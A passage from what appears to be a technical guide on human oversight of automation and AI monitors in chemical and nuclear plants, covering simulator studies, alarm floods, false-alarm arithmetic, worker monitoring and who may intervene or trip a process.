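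That criticism has merit, but the experiments with controllers and pilots gave conflicting results, so they can't settle whether trained people are immune to the lumberjack effect. In the experiment with air traffic controllers, more automation had no effect on performance after a breakdown. The meta-analysis cites the experiment with pilots as support for the effect, because more automation helped while it worked and did harm when it failed.

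In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning reported their own experiment with licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the behaviour of a whole plant. Eight crews of three operators carried out test procedures on a pressure relief system. Each crew worked with a computerised procedure system at four levels, ranging from manual work to a version that executed much of the procedure. During the tests a valve failed to close, and the crew had to notice and deal with it.

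Crews' measured situation awareness rose with automation, and neither their workload nor their performance on the valve failure differed significantly. The lumberjack effect predicts instead that crews with more automation would know less about the plant and handle the failure worse.

The operators' opinions were less favourable. The two researchers' 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, give statistics for what appears to be the same experiment, run in 2002. With more automation, operators reported poorer cooperation with it and more difficulty staying involved in the procedure.

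The slides report the sizes of these effects as partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of otherwise unexplained variation in scores that the level of automation accounts for. It was 0.41 for cooperation and 0.20 for staying involved. The slides give 0.30 for situation awareness, but that figure comes from a test for a steady trend across the four levels. The comparable figure, calculated from the reported test statistic, is about 0.11. The operators' complaints were therefore a stronger result than the gain in awareness.

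Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to the study:

- **The wrong thing failed.** The valve broke, while the procedure system kept working. A tool that helps crews with plant faults might well improve their response to one.
- **The awareness measure was unsuitable.** The questionnaire asked which plant parameters were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
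- **The authors gave too little weight to the operators' ratings,** which fitted the lumberjack effect.
- **Eight crews may have been too few** to reveal a difference in performance.
- **Nobody measured routine performance,** so the study could not show a trade-off between good days and bad ones.

The first objection is the most important. The experiment tested whether crews using more automated procedures still notice when equipment breaks, and it found no sign that they noticed less. People who run plants also need to know this, but it is not the harm that Bainbridge described. The experiment would have tested that harm if the procedure system had skipped a step or indicated to the crew that the valve had closed.

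The small number of crews limits even that finding. If one crew in eight mishandled the valve when working manually and three in eight did so with the most automation, a serious error would have become three times as common, but a statistical test on eight crews would not detect the increase. Repetition is also a problem, because a crew that has already met one failed valve is likely to look for the next, whereas a crew at a real plant may have gone years without seeing one.

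Jamieson and Skraaning had anticipated some of the criticism in their slides. They replied that other experiments at the same laboratory had used similar methods and found the expected effects. They also said that scores on the awareness questionnaire differed between scenarios. This makes it less likely that their methods were insensitive, but it doesn't address the criticism about valve positions.

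### Other simulator evidence from nuclear plants

Jamieson and Skraaning present three more experiments, all with conventional automation. In one from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% reactor power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers expected to find operators who had lost track of the plant. They searched the performance data, video and simulator logs and found 17 probable cases. After plant experts examined these, the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

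This study is a better test of Bainbridge's argument, because the automation controlled the plant and the operators were unfamiliar with that kind of automation. But it was exploratory, and it varied staffing, displays and scenario difficulty at the same time, so an effect of automation could have been hard to isolate.

A 2002 experiment in a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF compared levels of procedure automation. Routine work was more efficient with automated procedures, but the researchers found no effect on situation awareness, workload or performance during failures. The experiment is weak evidence about real crews because participants worked alone, did not have to use the procedure system, and are described in the slides as mostly engineers in one place and licensed operators in another.

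The oldest experiment, from 1998, raises doubts about the scale itself. Plant experts had classed six realistic scenarios as high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce those classes by counting the active automatic devices and timing how long each one ran, but they could justify almost any classification depending on the formula they used. A real plant has hundreds of interlocks and controllers that start and stop during an event, so its engineers can't simply look up its degree of automation and use that to predict the harm.

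The student experiments make it likely that automation harms recovery when someone has learned a task in a few hours and the automation then stops. The nuclear experiments suggest that licensed crews with years of training are more resilient, at least when equipment fails and the automation keeps working. None of these experiments shows how a licensed crew responds when highly reliable automation gives a wrong instruction for the first time in years.

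The reactor team should plan for slower recovery until its own tests show otherwise. If the effect turns out not to be real, the plant will have paid for some unnecessary simulator sessions. If the team ignores an effect that is real, an operator may recover more slowly than planned during a runaway reaction.

### Expert signallers and the shape of workload

Railway signalling gives a closer view of what experts do while automation works. Balfe and colleagues studied six signallers from a large London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there. A signaller authorises trains to move and decides which goes first at a junction. All six worked in a training simulator with the same timetable under three arrangements:

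- **Manual:** the signaller set every route.
- **Medium automation:** trains followed routes that the signaller had set up in advance, and he changed the route for any exception.
- **High automation:** software called Automatic Route Setting used the timetable to choose routes and resolve conflicts between trains.

The systems were conventional ones that British signallers already used. Each run lasted 30 minutes. Halfway through, a researcher announced that a busy station platform had closed, and the signaller had to route trains around it. The signaller rated his workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes.

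| | Manual | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload before the closure | 4.4 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Workload after the closure | 5.5 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Performance against the timetable | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Time spent leaning back and watching | 22 seconds | 236 seconds | 365 seconds |

High automation gave the lowest workload throughout and the most consistent performance. Its performance advantage over medium automation was not statistically significant, and two of the six signallers did better with medium automation. A railway might get most of the benefit from the simpler medium system.

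The increase in workload matters more for oversight than the average workload. With high automation, workload roughly doubled when the platform closed, because the signaller had to take over setting routes from the software. Under the other two arrangements, it rose by only about one point. Balfe and colleagues suggest that part of the increase came from the mental effort of getting involved again. A staffing plan based on average workload would not account for this increase, and could leave one person covering two areas when both need attention.

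The researchers recorded when signallers sat back from the screens and when they sat up to watch. With high automation, signallers leaned back much more during normal running and much less after the closure. This looks more like saving effort than complacency. Some remained actively involved throughout. The time spent watching varied far more between signallers with automation than without it, so a manager can't assume that two operators at the same desk are monitoring in the same way.

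Signallers also used "reminders" to stop the software from choosing routes they didn't want. A reminder blocks a piece of track so that nobody sends a train onto it, and the designers had intended it as a safety device. With high automation, signallers spent about 14 seconds applying reminders, compared with 2 or 3 seconds under the other arrangements. This workaround suggests that they needed a more direct way to tell the software what to do.

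The experiment does not answer the central question about failure. A researcher announced the closure, so nobody had to detect it. The simulator gave one score for the whole run, so Balfe and colleagues could not compare performance in normal and disrupted running. They did not measure situation awareness, because no validated method existed for signalling. Half an hour is also too short for much boredom to set in.

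### Showing people what the automation is doing

If operators lose track of automation because they can't see it working, better displays might help. Transparency here means that the operator can directly observe what the automation is responsible for, what it is doing and what effect it has. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, warn that engineers in other fields use the word to mean the opposite, technology so smooth that the user doesn't notice it. They analyse the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as a case in which designers deliberately kept an automatic flight-control function out of the pilots' view. A buyer whose tender asks only for "transparent AI" could therefore get a system that hides what it is doing.

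Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested displays that make conventional automation visible in three full-scope simulator experiments with licensed nuclear crews. In the first two experiments, the displays showed the activity of individual automatic devices, such as an interlock that prevents an unsafe action or a controller that regulates pressure. Crews appeared to perform better with these displays.

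In the third experiment, an automated agent took control of the plant and carried out the procedures itself, while separate displays showed what it was doing. The benefits did not appear again. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the principle from individual devices to agents.

The difference could have several causes. One may be how much the operator has to follow. When a display shows that an interlock is holding a valve shut, she has one fact to check against the valve. When an agent executes a long procedure, she has to follow its goal, current step and next step as well as the plant. But both the automation and the displays differed between the experiments, so the failure to replicate doesn't show which was responsible. Still, it shows that a display's success with one kind of automation is poor evidence that a display for another kind will succeed.

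Experiments with military decision aids and robots also gave mixed results. Many used a model that arranges the information into levels, covering the aid's goals, its reasoning and its predictions. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed attempts to validate this model:

| Outcome | Effect of showing more |
|---|---|
| Task performance | Sometimes improved as the model predicts, sometimes did not |
| Workload | Mostly weak or no effect; in one case, a large effect on some aspects of workload |
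| Trust | Sometimes a convincing effect, sometimes only in part of the data |
| Situation awareness | Small effects in one experiment, none in another; three papers reported no results for it |

The model is meant to support situation awareness, so the result in the last row is disappointing. Designers had also interpreted the levels differently, so the same information could appear at one level in one display and at a different level in another. A plant should therefore ask a supplier for the screen it proposes and the evidence for that screen, because a claim that the product explains its reasoning is too general to be useful.

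### Detecting the errors of AI

The experiments above concern conventional automation and decision aids. Some of their results may carry over to AI, since an operator who stops practising will lose skill whatever kind of software has replaced her. But errors could be harder to notice with AI. When a procedure system stops, the screen freezes or a step fails to run, whereas a language model can give a wrong diagnosis as fluently as a right one, so the screen may show no sign of a fault.

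The two 2026 simulations of language models in chemical plants had no operators, so they can't show how well people would notice a model's mistakes. Adding an operator to Alhazmi's safety-critical episodes would not have tested this, because the model gave no wrong diagnosis in them.

A useful measure of detection has to count both the wrong answers that people reject and the right ones. Suppose an AI monitor gives operators 200 diagnoses, of which 10 are wrong. The supplier then adds a written explanation to each, with these invented results:

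| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses rejected, of 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Right diagnoses rejected, of 190 | 20 | 43 |
| Correct decisions, of 200 | 174 | 153 |

A supplier could truthfully report that explanations helped operators catch 50% more errors, even if the operators had only become more sceptical of all advice and were no better at telling good advice from bad. A confidence score could have the same result if it makes people reject more low-scoring advice, including advice that was right.

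The extra scepticism could still be useful. If the reactor operator rejects a correct diagnosis, it takes her about 4 minutes to find the cause herself. If she accepts a wrong one that misses a leaking coil, she might start the pump by hand and send water into the reactor. When she has time to spare, it is better to doubt too often than too rarely. When only 3 minutes remain, she doesn't have time to repeat the diagnosis, so if she doubts it, she should stop the reaction.

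The reactor team has asked for a display of the readings that conflict with the monitor's diagnosis. This resembles the device displays from the first two nuclear experiments more than the agent displays from the third, because the operator can check each reading against an instrument. It is a reasonable choice, but those experiments didn't include a learned system that could give a wrong diagnosis with high confidence. The display also depends on the monitor selecting the right readings. If the error that produced a wrong diagnosis also hides the conflicting evidence, the operator will see only readings that agree with the diagnosis. She needs at least one independent reading that the monitor can't filter, such as the reactor temperature from the trip's own sensor.

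## When AI monitors the plant or the people in it

The reactor team assigned its AI monitor to compare pump power with temperature, in case the flow meter is wrong, and to rank the possible causes of a fault. Companies already sell products that do similar work. Their announcements don't always make clear whether a system is in daily use, on trial at a few sites or still in a laboratory, so a buyer has to find out before relying on the system.

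### What plants use now

Most of the AI that US nuclear plants have announced works with documents. *Действующие ядерные реакторы США подключили к ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of IEEE Spectrum's reporting, says that AI tools became available at nearly all of the country's 94 operating reactors in 2026 and came into use at most of them. Its headline, roughly "Operating US nuclear reactors connected to AI", is misleading because the tools search archives, help staff draft reports for regulators and find out how plants solved similar problems before.

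One of these tools is NIVA, a virtual assistant from Atomic Canyon. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes two parts, one that answers questions using regulations and industry guidance and one that finds reports of past events. The company trained its search models on more than 53 million pages of NRC documents. In August 2026, Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* reported "fleetwide availability", which means that member plants can have NIVA, not that all their staff use it.

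The operators' statements are more cautious. Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors and took part in a six-month pilot, said it was "exploring" how AI tools could help employees find and apply the industry's expertise. The Diablo Canyon plant in California announced its own document tool in November 2024. Its owner, PG&E, hopes to cut searches from hours to seconds, according to Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power*.

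The reach of another supplier, Nuclearn, is less clear. *Nuclearn gets $10.5M to help the nuclear industry embrace AI* (De Chant, 2025) gives the company's figure as more than 65 reactors worldwide, while the Russian article gives more than 65 American companies, possibly because someone confused reactors with customers.

People in the industry agree that AI should not control reactors. Atomic Canyon's chief executive expects people to remain necessary in running plants for the foreseeable future. The American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025) quotes the nuclear engineer Xingang Zhao, who doesn't expect the industry to let AI "take control" of reactors. POWER reports that Idaho National Laboratory and NVIDIA are working on a demonstration of an autonomous reactor driven by AI, so De Chant's September 2025 statement that nobody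 was proposing to let an AI run a reactor is no longer quite true. The demonstration is a research project, not a commercial plant.

AI can affect safety decisions even when it has no access to the controls. Suppose an operator asks a document assistant for a pump's lowest safe flow and receives a figure from a superseded procedure. She still makes the decision, but with the wrong number. Atomic Canyon is also developing a troubleshooting assistant that would bring its software closer to diagnosis, with a pilot planned for later in 2026.

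Much of the work on monitoring equipment is still research. An algorithm at Argonne National Laboratory detected slight fouling in a heat-transfer component, according to Federal News Network's *Powering the future*. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes how Argonne has also combined a diagnostic tool with generative AI that explains the diagnosis to operators. EE Power's *Can AI Keep Nuclear Plants Safe* covers Idaho National Laboratory's work on video monitoring and on software that sorts plants' problem reports.

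| What the AI monitors | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documents and past events | NIVA | Available to US nuclear plants |
| Process readings, to predict alarms | Honeywell's control room assistant | On sale since March 2026, after pilots |
| Gradual wear in equipment | Argonne's fouling detector | Research |
| Problem reports and video | Idaho National Laboratory's tools | Research and development |
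| Operators' pulse, gaze and use of the controls | Simulator experiments in Europe | Research |

Suppliers also sell cameras that look for escaping gas, workers without hard hats or drivers with drooping eyelids, and tags that warn a driver when someone on foot is near. Some mines already use the driver-monitoring cameras in their trucks.

### Five to ten minutes' warning

In March, Honeywell (2026) launched an assistant that compares a plant's live readings with its past data and uses language models to warn operators of trouble. Chevron and TotalEnergies were among the companies that tried it. Honeywell reports that the assistant's predictions came an average of 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm would have sounded. SME Channels' *Honeywell Unveils AI-Powered Experion Cognition* repeats the figure for a larger product that includes the assistant, but it also relies on Honeywell.

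The figure comes from the vendor, Honeywell, whose announcement doesn't include how many alarms the assistant missed or predicted wrongly. The warning times could also vary widely. If half the warnings came 14 minutes early and half came 1 minute early, the average would be 7.5 minutes, but half the warnings would be almost useless.

Such a claim is hard to check because when an operator acts on a prediction and no alarm follows, the log looks the same whether she prevented the alarm or the prediction was wrong. A plant can avoid this problem by recording the assistant's predictions for a few months without showing them to anyone, then comparing them with the alarms that sounded.

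The benefit also depends on how the fault develops. A cooling pump with a worn bearing may run hot for an hour before it fails, but a pump that loses its power supply stops without warning. The reactor team should therefore keep its 12-minute budget and treat any early warning as extra time.

### Why most alerts can be false

A monitor that looks for precursors, the early signs of a fault, has four possible outcomes. A hit is an alert for a real precursor, and a miss is a real precursor with no alert. A false alarm is an alert when nothing is wrong, and a correct silence is no alert when nothing is wrong. The base rate is the share of time in which a real precursor is present.

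Suppose a plant divides about a year of operation into 100,000 five-minute windows, 100 of which contain a precursor. The monitor detects 95% of the precursors and raises a false alarm in 2% of the other windows.

| | 2% false-alarm rate | 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 95 | 95 |
| Misses | 5 | 5 |
| False alarms | 1,998 | About 100 |
| Correct silences | 97,902 | About 99,800 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 4.5% | 49% |

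The formula for the last row is:

share of real alerts = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

At the 2% false-alert rate, the share of alerts that are true is 0.00095 ÷ (0.00095 + 0.01998), or 4.5%. The operator gets about 21 false alerts for each true one. A supplier could still advertise the monitor as 98% accurate, although a monitor that never gave an alert would be 99.9% accurate.

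The false-alarm rate has to be roughly as low as the base rate for even half the alerts to be real. Raising the alert threshold reduces false alarms but usually lowers the hit rate too. If a higher threshold cut false alarms to 0.1% and the hit rate to 60%, the plant would get 60 true alerts and about 100 false ones, and would miss 40 precursors instead of 5. Reaching 0.1% without lowering the hit rate requires a better monitor or better sensors.

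Whether 4.5% is acceptable depends on what the operator has to do about each alert. If she only glances at a graph for ten seconds, 95 real warnings a year may be well worth the effort. If each alert sends someone out among hot pipework, they probably aren't. Richard Vilim of Argonne similarly says that nobody wants to maintain equipment that doesn't need it.

### Alarm floods

In this example, one monitor produces about six alerts a day, which an operator could handle easily. But a plant might buy one for every pump, compressor and heat exchanger, and fifty monitors would produce about 300 alerts a day on top of the existing alarms.

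The British alarm guide, EEMUA 191, rates an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes in steady running as very likely to be acceptable. One every ten minutes is 144 a day, which the fifty monitors would exceed by themselves. For the first ten minutes after a major upset, the guide rates fewer than 10 alarms as manageable and more than 100 as definitely excessive. The American standard ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, treat more than 10 alarms in ten minutes as a flood.

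The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994 shows how far an alarm flood can exceed those limits. A lightning storm had disturbed the plant that morning, and operators struggled for several hours to stabilise it. The control system showed a valve as open when it was shut, and liquid hydrocarbons built up behind it. They eventually overflowed into the flare system, broke a pipe and exploded. HSE's investigators found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, one every 2.4 seconds. They also criticised the poor prioritisation of the alarms and the lack of a display giving an overview of the process.

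The automation at Milford Haven was conventional. An AI monitor might have grouped the alarms that had a common cause, but it might also have accepted the false valve reading. A simple calculation that requires no AI, comparing the liquid entering the vessel with the liquid leaving it, would have revealed the problem despite that reading.

Ranking alarms by importance can help too. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants were mostly chemical engineering students, and the analysis covered 87 of them. One group worked with ordinary alarms and another with a system that prioritised the critical ones, but neither had AI. These two groups performed much the same when there were few alarms.

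In the hardest scenario, a cooling fault caused an alarm flood, and each participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. In the group with prioritised alarms, significantly fewer people let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm, and the temperature stayed stable for longer. The number of alarms did not differ significantly between the groups, so the ranking itself probably helped. However, the group with ordinary alarms set the cooling control more accurately.

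### First filter, second reader or independent monitor

A plant can combine a person and an AI monitor in several ways, and the number of problems the pair misses can vary greatly with the arrangement. One example is the sorting of condition reports at nuclear plants. Experienced staff spend tens of hours reading reports of everything from broken office chairs to leaks, according to Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*. Idaho National Laboratory's MIRACLE software is meant to help.

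Suppose 100 reports describe serious problems, and the AI and the staff would each miss 10 of them. For now, assume that their mistakes are unrelated and that staff accept every correct alert from the AI.

| Arrangement | What happens | Serious reports missed |
|---|---|---|
| First filter | Staff read only the reports that the AI flags | 19 |
| Second reader | Staff read every report, then the AI checks those they dismissed | 1 |
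| Independent monitor | Staff and the AI both assess every report separately, and either can raise a concern | 1 |

The filter saves the most time, but it misses more serious reports than either the staff or the AI would alone. The AI removes 10 of 100 serious reports, and the staff then overlook 9 of the remaining 90. A filter therefore suits reports about minor problems, such as office chairs, better than reports about leaks. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *How Applied AI is Extending Nuclear Plant Operations and Capacity* recommends that AI flag and prioritise while qualified people make the final decision. This protects the plant from false alarms, but people can't make decisions about problems the AI never showed them.

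The other two arrangements miss only 1 in 100 because a 10% chance multiplied by a 10% chance is 1%. This figure holds only if the misses are independent. In practice, a badly written report is hard for everyone to interpret, and both an operator and a model can misread an unclear trend.

THERP, a method for estimating human error that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published for the NRC in 1983, has formulas for the probability of a second miss once the first has happened. They are based on N, the probability of the second miss on its own. The figures here use 10% for both monitors.

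| Dependence | Formula | Second monitor misses after the first has | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 23% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

Under high dependence, adding a second monitor cuts misses only from 10% to 5.5%, although the plant may have expected 1% when it bought the monitor. Swain and Guttmann developed these formulas for people, and choosing the level of dependence takes judgement, so the formulas are only a rough guide for AI. A plant with enough recorded faults can measure directly how often both monitors miss the same fault. If each monitor misses 20 of 200 recorded faults and 9 of those are the same, both monitors miss 4.5% of the faults, which is close to the 5.5% expected under high dependence.

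Designers can reduce dependence between the two monitors by giving them separate instruments and avoiding models trained on the same data. For the reactor, a pressure sensor with its own wiring would probably add more protection than a second AI model that reads the same instruments. Dependence can also develop through habit, if staff read less carefully because they know the AI will check. Having staff record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer helps keep the two judgements independent.

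### What happens when operators get AI advice

Most of this arithmetic assumes that people respond sensibly to alerts. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) tested how AI advice changes what people do in the simulated formaldehyde plant. The 47 participants (the reported group sizes, 23 and 25, add up to 48) each worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. Everyone had written procedures on screen. One group also had a box with AI suggestions, which named the likely cause before an alarm sounded and listed the steps to take.

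Two models produced the suggestions. A probabilistic model that drew on expert knowledge identified the fault and the right procedure, and gave a range for any control setting. A second model, trained by trial and error on the simulator, proposed an exact value. The box showed that value only if it fell within the range, so the model that was easier to understand served as a check on the other.

| Measure | Group with AI, compared with the group without |
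|---|---|
| Time to react and to recover | Shorter |
| Control settings | Closer to the procedure |
| Alarms, and displays opened | Fewer |
| Final state of the plant | About the same |
| Overall performance | Lower |
| Reported workload | Lower |
| Situation awareness | Lower |

In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), participants with the AI worked faster and more accurately, but the plant ended up in much the same condition. The abstracts of both versions of the paper say the AI increased situation awareness, but the comparison between the groups shows a decrease. Abbas and colleagues warn of reduced awareness and over-reliance on the system in the introduction to the 2025 journal version.

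The lower overall performance is harder to interpret. Abbas and colleagues define performance in one place by recovery time and in another by how correctly participants stabilised the plant. The AI group recovered faster, so the first definition doesn't fit the result. Abbas and colleagues also scaled the scores from 0 to 1 and averaged them across scenarios, which hides the size of the differences in minutes.

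The alarm flood was the hardest test. Participants with AI had trouble both recovering the plant and following the suggested values closely, in the situation where operators would most need the advice to work. Eye tracking also showed that some participants relied on the AI alone, some ignored it and used the written procedures, and others compared the two.

Abbas and colleagues cite a more favourable result from 2012, when Hsieh and colleagues gave 32 graduate students a decision aid for choosing procedures in a nuclear plant. Errors and decision time both fell by 25%. Neither study involved experienced crews, so both are better evidence about new operators than about veterans.

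The participants also had too little time with the AI to form habits. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials, mostly in medicine, of algorithms that advise people. Only 51 allowed for the possibility that people's behaviour changes with repeated use. Wang and Baiocchi distinguish four effects, illustrated below with invented figures for operators diagnosing 100 faults.

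| Operators | Wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Never had AI | 20 |
| Using AI for the first time | 10 |
| Using AI after a year with it | 14 |
| Working without AI after a year with it | 26 |

The immediate effect is 10 fewer errors, but habituation adds 4 back, perhaps because operators have become less careful or tired of false alerts. The global effect, which is the difference between always having AI and never having it, is therefore 6 fewer errors. The skilling effect appears when the AI is unavailable, when operators make 6 more errors than they would if the plant had never bought it. A trial with new users would have shown only the initial reduction of 10 errors.

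### Drift, sensor faults and checking the monitor

Drift in the monitor may not show up in the number of alerts. In the example of 100,000 windows, if the hit rate falls from 95% to 70%, missed precursors rise from 5 to 30. Total alerts drop only from 2,093 to 2,068, a change of about 1% that would be easy to miss.

An engineer can look for this decline by replaying recorded faults to the monitor each month. If it used to detect 38 out of 40 and now detects 28, something has changed in the software. But old recordings can't show how well it works with a new feedstock. For that, the engineer can review recent genuine alarms from the conventional system and check whether the monitor gave any warning before them. This check covers only faults serious enough to reach an alarm limit.

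Fouling in a heat exchanger builds up slowly, so a model that the supplier retrains every month on recent data may learn that the fouled condition is normal. The engineer should keep some readings from when the equipment was clean and compare the retrained model's alerts against them.

Sensor faults need a separate test. The engineer can freeze one reading at a time in a copy of the software and see which plant faults the software then misses. If a stuck flow meter makes both the AI monitor and the low-flow alarm miss a drop in flow, the plant has less protection than two independent monitors would give it.

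A monitor may be silent because the reactor is healthy or because the monitor stopped receiving data an hour ago. The screen should show the time of the last reading and which sensors are missing, and a simple timer, which doesn't need AI, should raise an alarm if the data stop.

A second AI model could do some of this checking, but if it uses the same data, it may share the faults it is supposed to find. A named engineer should be responsible for the tests, and operators should have a quick way to report problems the monitor missed. Otherwise, operators will fix these problems themselves and the engineer will never hear that the monitor failed.

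### Watching the workers

Some AI systems monitor people instead of equipment. The safety argument for this is strongest when a worker is in immediate danger and can't see it, as when a truck is reversing towards someone on foot. A warning can prevent the injury, and the system doesn't need to identify the person or keep a record.

Fatigue is harder to measure. Suppose drivers at a mine work 1,000 shifts, and 10 involve dangerous fatigue. A camera detects 9 of the 10, but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the other 990 shifts, or about 50, so only about 15% of its alerts are real. A false alert is a small annoyance if it only sounds a buzzer in the cab. But if alerts go to a manager with the driver's name, about 50 will wrongly mark someone as unfit to drive, and the drivers will soon have good reason to distrust the camera.

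Researchers are also trying to predict which operators are about to fail. Abbas and colleagues report 95.8% accuracy for a model that used plant data and the operator's actions in their simulator. Failure should be much rarer in a working control room than in scenarios designed to be difficult, so even with the same error rates, a much larger share of the model's alerts would be false.

Amazu and colleagues consider eye trackers and similar devices too intrusive for daily work, and propose using the records that control systems already keep of alarms, displays and commands. Operators then don't have to wear a device, but the privacy problem remains. They can't run the plant without leaving a record, so they can't opt out as they could by taking off a headset, and they may not know that anyone is analysing the data.

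More accurate predictions may also require more personal data. Amazu and colleagues cite a study in which the best models classified workload correctly 61% of the time using data from a crew, and about 72% when the researchers trained them for a single operator. A company that wanted the higher accuracy would need to build a profile of each operator.

Monitoring can change the behaviour it measures. Amazu and colleagues suggest that opening many procedures or displays can be a sign of poor situation awareness. If operators learn that the software lowers their scores for this, they may stop looking things up, which would raise their scores but make the plant less safe.

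Monitoring can also discourage people from reporting problems. Suppose near-miss reports at a site fall from 40 a year to 10 after managers install cameras and start using the footage in disciplinary cases. The site may be safer, or people may have stopped admitting to mistakes that the cameras didn't catch. Managers could compare the reports with records of things that are harder to hide, such as equipment damage and the use of first-aid supplies. If those haven't fallen as well, the cameras have probably led people to withhold about 30 reports a year, including some about hazards that no camera can see.

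A company can reduce these risks by sending the alert to the worker first, deleting data once the danger has passed and agreeing with worker representatives that nobody will use the data for discipline. The agreement has to cover difficult cases, such as a driver at a mine who ignores five fatigue alerts in one night. The mine would have to act, and drivers are more likely to accept this if they know the rule beforehand. The mine should also review the roster, because repeated fatigue alerts at the end of 12-hour shifts indicate a problem with the shifts.

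## Deciding who may intervene

A fatigue alert at a mine helps only if the driver can pull over, a dispatcher can call the truck in, or the truck can brake automatically. The reactor team has decided who notices a cooling failure and who finds the cause, but it also has to write down what each person, AI system and protective device may do in response without approval.

### Five powers

| Power | What the holder may do | In the reactor |
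|---|---|---|
| Advise | Recommend an action that others may ignore | The AI monitor names a likely cause |
| Veto | Block an action that someone or something else proposes or starts | The operator cancels a pump start because she suspects a leaking coil |
| Pause | Hold the process or the automation at its present step | The AI monitor holds back the next dose of an ingredient |
| Change | Alter a setting, or start and stop equipment, while the process runs | Fixed logic starts the standby pump |
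| Shut down | End the process by a prepared route | The trip injects the chemical that stops the reaction |

Who should hold each power depends on how much time is available, whether anyone can undo the action, how serious the consequences of a false intervention would be, and how good the holder's information is.

The power to advise is the easiest to give to AI, because wrong advice does no direct harm. But operators need time to check it. If a check takes 4 minutes and only 3 remain, the operator has to ignore the advice or accept it without checking it.

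Anyone with a veto needs good information, because they have to understand an action before it happens. If the operator wrongly vetoes an energy-saving change, the plant loses a little money and she can withdraw the veto, but wrongly vetoing the trip may let the reactor run away. She should therefore be able to veto the AI monitor's changes easily, but should not be able to veto the trip during an emergency. Where the physics is clear, a fixed interlock can block an action automatically, such as starting the pump when the coil is leaking.

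Weak evidence can justify pausing a process that stays stable while paused. Holding back an ingredient for five minutes does little harm, so the AI monitor could do it on a suspicion. Nobody should be able to pause the sequence that restores cooling, because the process may become unstable without cooling.

Each setting needs its own limit on the power to change the process. Software can make small, reversible changes by itself, but an operator should make large ones. If the evidence is a noise at the pump, the field operator may be the best person to decide.

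Shutdown has to work with little time and poor information, so a fixed trip should be able to trigger it, as should anyone on shift who sees a danger. The AI monitor probably shouldn't, because the one in the earlier example, which raised 1,998 false alarms a year, would shut the plant down more than five times a day.

A simple formula shows how much evidence an action needs. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *M* the harm from failing to act and *F* the harm from acting needlessly, it is better to act when:

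*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a runaway would do 100 times as much harm as losing a batch, the threshold is 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. This threshold applies near the deadline, when no other remedy is left.

### When stopping adds danger

A shutdown is an operation that can itself go wrong. A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so its cooling has to continue. Stopping the fans in a coal mine can let gas build up. A train that is on fire in a tunnel is usually safer if it leaves the tunnel before stopping. In the chemical reactor, stopping the feed doesn't remove the unreacted material already in the vessel, and stopping the stirrer could create hot spots.

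POWER's *No Boots on Deck?* reports that crews on an offshore oil platform have to shut down or restart pumps, compressors and subsurface drives in a precise sequence. One wrong step can mean losing up to a week of production or require technicians to fly out by helicopter. The article is an industry viewpoint and deals mainly with cost, but hurried restarts and helicopter flights also put people at risk.

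Stopping the AI is different from stopping the process. Suppose the AI monitor has cut the feed by 15% to keep the reactor cool, and the operator presses a button marked "AI off". The button could hold the feed at the reduced rate, restore the previous rate or begin a shutdown. Restoring the previous rate would send more material into a hot reactor. The specification has to define what the button does, and the label should make that clear.

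### How an automatic trip works

In a trip, a sensor takes a reading, logic compares it with a limit, and a device such as a valve or circuit breaker acts. Designers often choose a valve that a spring moves to its safe position when the power fails, so a broken cable causes a trip instead of preventing one. The trip then stays in force until someone resets it.

The limit has to leave time for the trip to work. Suppose the reactor can't recover above 130°C, its temperature is rising by 4°C a minute, and the sensor and the chemical together take 1 minute to respond. The sensor may also read 2°C too low. The limit must be 130 − 4 − 2 = 124°C. The reactor would reach 124°C about 1.5 minutes before it reached 130°C, so the operator has until minute 10.5, not minute 12, to restore cooling without losing the batch.

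One sensor is rarely enough. In the table, sensors are assumed to fail independently, each with a 1% chance of missing a real danger and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm.

| Arrangement | Misses a real danger | Trips falsely |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Two sensors, either can trip | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 2% | 0.01% |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

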